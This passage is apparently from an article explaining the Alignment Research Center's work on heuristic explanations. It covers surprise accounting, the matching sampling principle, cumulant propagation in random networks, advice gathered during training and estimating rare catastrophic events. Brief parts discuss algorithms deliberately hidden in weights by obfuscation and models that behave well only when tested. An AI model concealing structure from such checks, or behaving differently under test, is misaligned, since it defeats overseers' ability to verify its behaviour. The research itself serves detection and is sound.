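| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
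| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The bottom half is the exact negation of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, per input. Describing the pattern of NOT gates alone takes almost as many bits as it saves. But combined with a matching pattern of AND and OR gates, it implies that the two halves always give opposite answers, so one of them must be TRUE.

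In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but that isn't always so. For a circuit that computes a secure hash function, the best explanation would probably treat the output as random.

The total surprise also indicates when to stop looking for a better explanation. If it is about as large as the number of bits of selection that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a shorter explanation. For a trained network, Gabriel Wu took this number of bits to be roughly the number of weights, or less if the behaviour isn't sensitive to their exact values. He had not added up the surprise in his own explanation, but strongly suspected that it exceeded this limit. Although his estimate was accurate, it was therefore probably not a good explanation by ARC's standard.

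### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now compares its estimators with random sampling. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error is then the output's variance divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well in the same computing time.

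In the notation of the post, M_θ(c, x) is the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c selects one of many questions about the network. The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and that for all weights θ there is an explanation π, at most about as long as θ, for which

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

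The estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. The random question c prevents π from simply containing the answer.

G must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, G's estimates may not rely on the assumption that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. Suppose the available arguments lead to an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, using 1 for the 100 tested inputs and still using 0 for the rest. To give 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

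ARC expects such explanations to exist because of what it calls the no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that any behaviour too unusual to be chance has a structural reason. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when the presumption of independence predicts 50%. The reason might be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would include the fact that only those ten bits matter, but not the 49% figure, which has no further reason behind it and which the estimator can compute by checking the combinations. Unstructured detail like this therefore lengthens the estimator's computation but not the explanation.

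### Cumulant propagation through a random network

A network with random weights contains only noise, so its explanation should be empty. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained multilayer perceptrons, which alternate weight matrices with a nonlinear function. Every layer has the same width n, the weights are independent with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over all inputs.

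The estimator has to use a network's actual weights, not only their statistics, to estimate its average output. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, someone who knew only the variance of the weights would have to guess zero, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive. In any particular network, the true average of an output is typically about 0.8 away from zero.

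It does so by tracking cumulants, numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. For the inputs, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are zero.

The first weight matrix is easy to handle. If a layer's inputs have means μ and covariances Σ, multiplying the inputs by W gives means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ, and a similar exact rule holds for higher orders. After the first matrix, each unit's variance is about 2. The covariance of two different units is only about 2/√n in size, or 0.125 at width n = 256, because their random weights are unrelated.

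ReLU is harder because it is not linear. The method approximates it with a series of polynomials, chosen to fit best where a bell curve puts most of its values. For two different units with mean zero, standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ, and covariance c, the series begins

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_i),\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_j)\big]\approx \frac{c}{4}+\frac{c^2}{4\pi\sigma_i\sigma_j}.$$

With c = 0.125, the two terms are 0.031 and 0.0006. Later terms are smaller, so the program can leave them out. In a wider network the covariances are smaller, so leaving out these terms does even less harm. Random weights help because they keep different units nearly independent.

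This shortcut fails for a unit's covariance with itself, because that is the unit's variance, which is about 2 and does not shrink with width. The program therefore separates out the terms in which a unit appears more than once and calculates them more precisely. Wu and colleagues found that without this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

After ReLU, the distribution is no longer a bell curve, so the program also records higher-order cumulants, up to a chosen order K. It then repeats both steps for each layer and reports the means at the output, without ever running an input through the network.

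### Error and cost compared with sampling

At a fixed depth, the method's mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. For K = 2 and a width of 256, this is about 1/65,536, ignoring constant factors. Sampling would need 65,536 runs of the network for the same accuracy, while the method takes about as much computation as 256 runs.

Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial nonlinearities and requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². They tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256 and used 17 billion samples to estimate the true averages.

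| Hidden layers | Result of the faster versions compared with sampling at equal cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling at K = 4 |

They conjecture that the error grows with the number of layers L like (L/n)ᴷ, so a deeper network must also be wider. Nobody knows whether a method of this kind can match sampling for very deep or very narrow networks. Computation is measured in arithmetic operations, but the existing program spends most of its running time on steps that add little to that count. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms.

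Within these limits, the result shows that noise doesn't have to make explanations long. A random network has no pattern that could shorten a proof, yet its average output can be estimated accurately with an empty explanation. The estimator still has to read all the weights, so the computation is not short, but nobody has to explain their values. The guarantee holds on average over random networks, so it doesn't have to cover the worst case, which is what makes short proofs so weak.

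### What training changes

Trained weights are not independent. The resetting experiments of Zhang and colleagues suggest that later layers adapt to chance patterns in the random weights of earlier ones. Cumulant propagation also takes the trained weights as input, so it captures some of the effects of training. It leaves out high-order cumulants because they are small in random networks, but training can make them large.

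Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates in place of samples to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because it has good guarantees only for random weights. Apparent noise can also contain some structure, as Gross and colleagues found when they shuffled the residue of their network for finding the largest number.

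The difficulty for heuristic explanations therefore comes from structure that nobody has found yet. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and presuming independence only for the random part. But this requires a way to identify the structured part and use it in the estimate.

### Structure as advice

In 2026, ARC proposed giving the estimator a description of the structure as advice. ARC based the form of this advice on sophistication, which is the length of the part of a two-part description that captures regularities. Weights that would be very unusual as independent random draws may be typical of a more structured distribution. If the advice describes that distribution, an estimator that works for typical weights might also work for these.

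The Alignment Research Center outlined a version of this in 2025. Suppose an estimator works without advice whenever no shorter program can quickly reconstruct the weights. When such a program does exist, it would serve as the advice, and the estimator would analyse it instead of the weights. This approach relies on the hope that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also make the weights compressible.

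The compression must be quick to undo, as the example of AlphaZero shows. Its training program and seed would be short advice, but an estimator could use them only by repeating the training, which takes far longer than running the finished network many times. ARC suggests describing such a network with a series of longer but faster programs, which could serve as advice instead. The intermediate programs might contain the rules of thumb that the network learned, such as which moves to consider in a certain kind of position.

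ARC hopes to collect this advice during training. A second program would run alongside gradient descent and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights. This could take about as long as training, roughly doubling the total compute. The advice could be as long as the list of weights, and people might find it just as hard to understand. "Short" here means no longer than the network, a limit far above the 513 numbers that would describe a single pattern plus noise.

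The most advanced attempt at a trained network that ARC described in 2025 deals with a network that has one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. The advice given to the estimator contains the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believes a program could learn these coefficients alongside the training. To use them, the estimator must add up an infinite series. ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, but had only a partial solution for less extreme cases.

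In 2026 ARC still had no complete example of finding structure and turning it into useful advice. ARC acknowledged in its post that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and added that continued failure to solve simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

### Deliberately hidden structure

Some structure may be impossible to find in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from the program's inputs and outputs. If someone obfuscated a network this way, its weights would contain a definite algorithm but might be indistinguishable from noise in any practical test.

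ARC's main reason for watching the training process is that it may allow researchers to find an algorithm that is hard to see in the finished weights. ARC thinks this is likely to work, but has not shown it for any realistic network. The approach also requires access to training from the start, so it may not help with a model that a company has already trained.

The estimator may also be unable to check the advice. Suppose a training program tries many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's weights contain no pattern that explains its high average. A program with access to the search can record that selection took place, but the estimator can't confirm this from the weights. ARC accepts unverifiable advice because it wants a guarantee that holds on average over training runs for the whole procedure, including the program that writes the advice.

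### Deciding what to explain

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that a search for explanations would stop in the right place. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and nothing inside the network explains why the text does. But if a search can treat any such regularity as a brute fact, it could also treat the model's good behavior whenever someone tests it as a brute fact, which is what ARC wants to explain.

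Searching for deeper explanations everywhere would be no better. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity explains both. A program that rewards better explanations could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use. Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's full plan succeeds at about zero, and recalled that his colleagues usually gave it 10% to 20%.

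The researcher who returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen. Only facts about the training data would count as brute facts, and the search would prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas a statement that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. Unstructured details would no longer take up space in the explanation, because the estimator would deal with them by computing for longer.

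This answers the question of where to draw the line, but it makes the task larger. It also depends more heavily on the no-coincidence principle, to which the Hadamard conjecture may be a counterexample. The conjecture is that, for every multiple of 4, there is a square table with that many rows, all perpendicular to each other, whose entries are all 1 or −1. Mathematicians widely believe it, but Matolcsi reports that ARC's researchers could not find a simple heuristic reason for it.

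### Events rarer than the estimation error

ARC wants to use its estimators to find the probability that a model does something catastrophic. If that probability is one in a billion, an estimate with an error of one in ten thousand is useless. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* notes that guessing zero is already very accurate in absolute terms.

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not solve this. An event with a small probability p has a variance of about p, so the principle allows an error of about ε√p. This is smaller than p only if 1/ε² is greater than 1/p. For a one-in-a-billion event, that takes the computing time of more than a billion runs, as many as sampling would need. The estimator must therefore do much better than the principle requires.

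Treating noise as random does make explanations short for random networks. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an internal value exceeds 3 in networks with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Their typical error was below 30% even for probabilities of about two in a million, which are a hundred times too rare for that many samples to measure. Results for trained networks are less encouraging so far. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that analyse the internals of small transformers did better than naive sampling, but methods that treat the network as a black box did better still.

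Structure could in principle reduce the work much further. If a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and the conditions are independent, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Presuming independence reduces the work most for rare events, where it can also cause the largest errors.

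### The loss of a guarantee

A valid proof can guarantee that a network is at least 95% accurate, but a heuristic estimate can be too high or too low. On the damaged copies of the largest-number network, it was usually too high. No amount of searching can establish that every important connection has been found.

ARC's researchers consider proofs about large networks unworkable, so they seek guarantees that hold on average instead of certainty about one network. They hope that a thorough search for structure will make their estimates reliable in practice. They have proved such a guarantee for random networks, but the corresponding guarantee for trained networks, which would cover the average over random seeds, remains a conjecture. Even if it is true, the estimate for an individual network could, in rare cases, have a large error.
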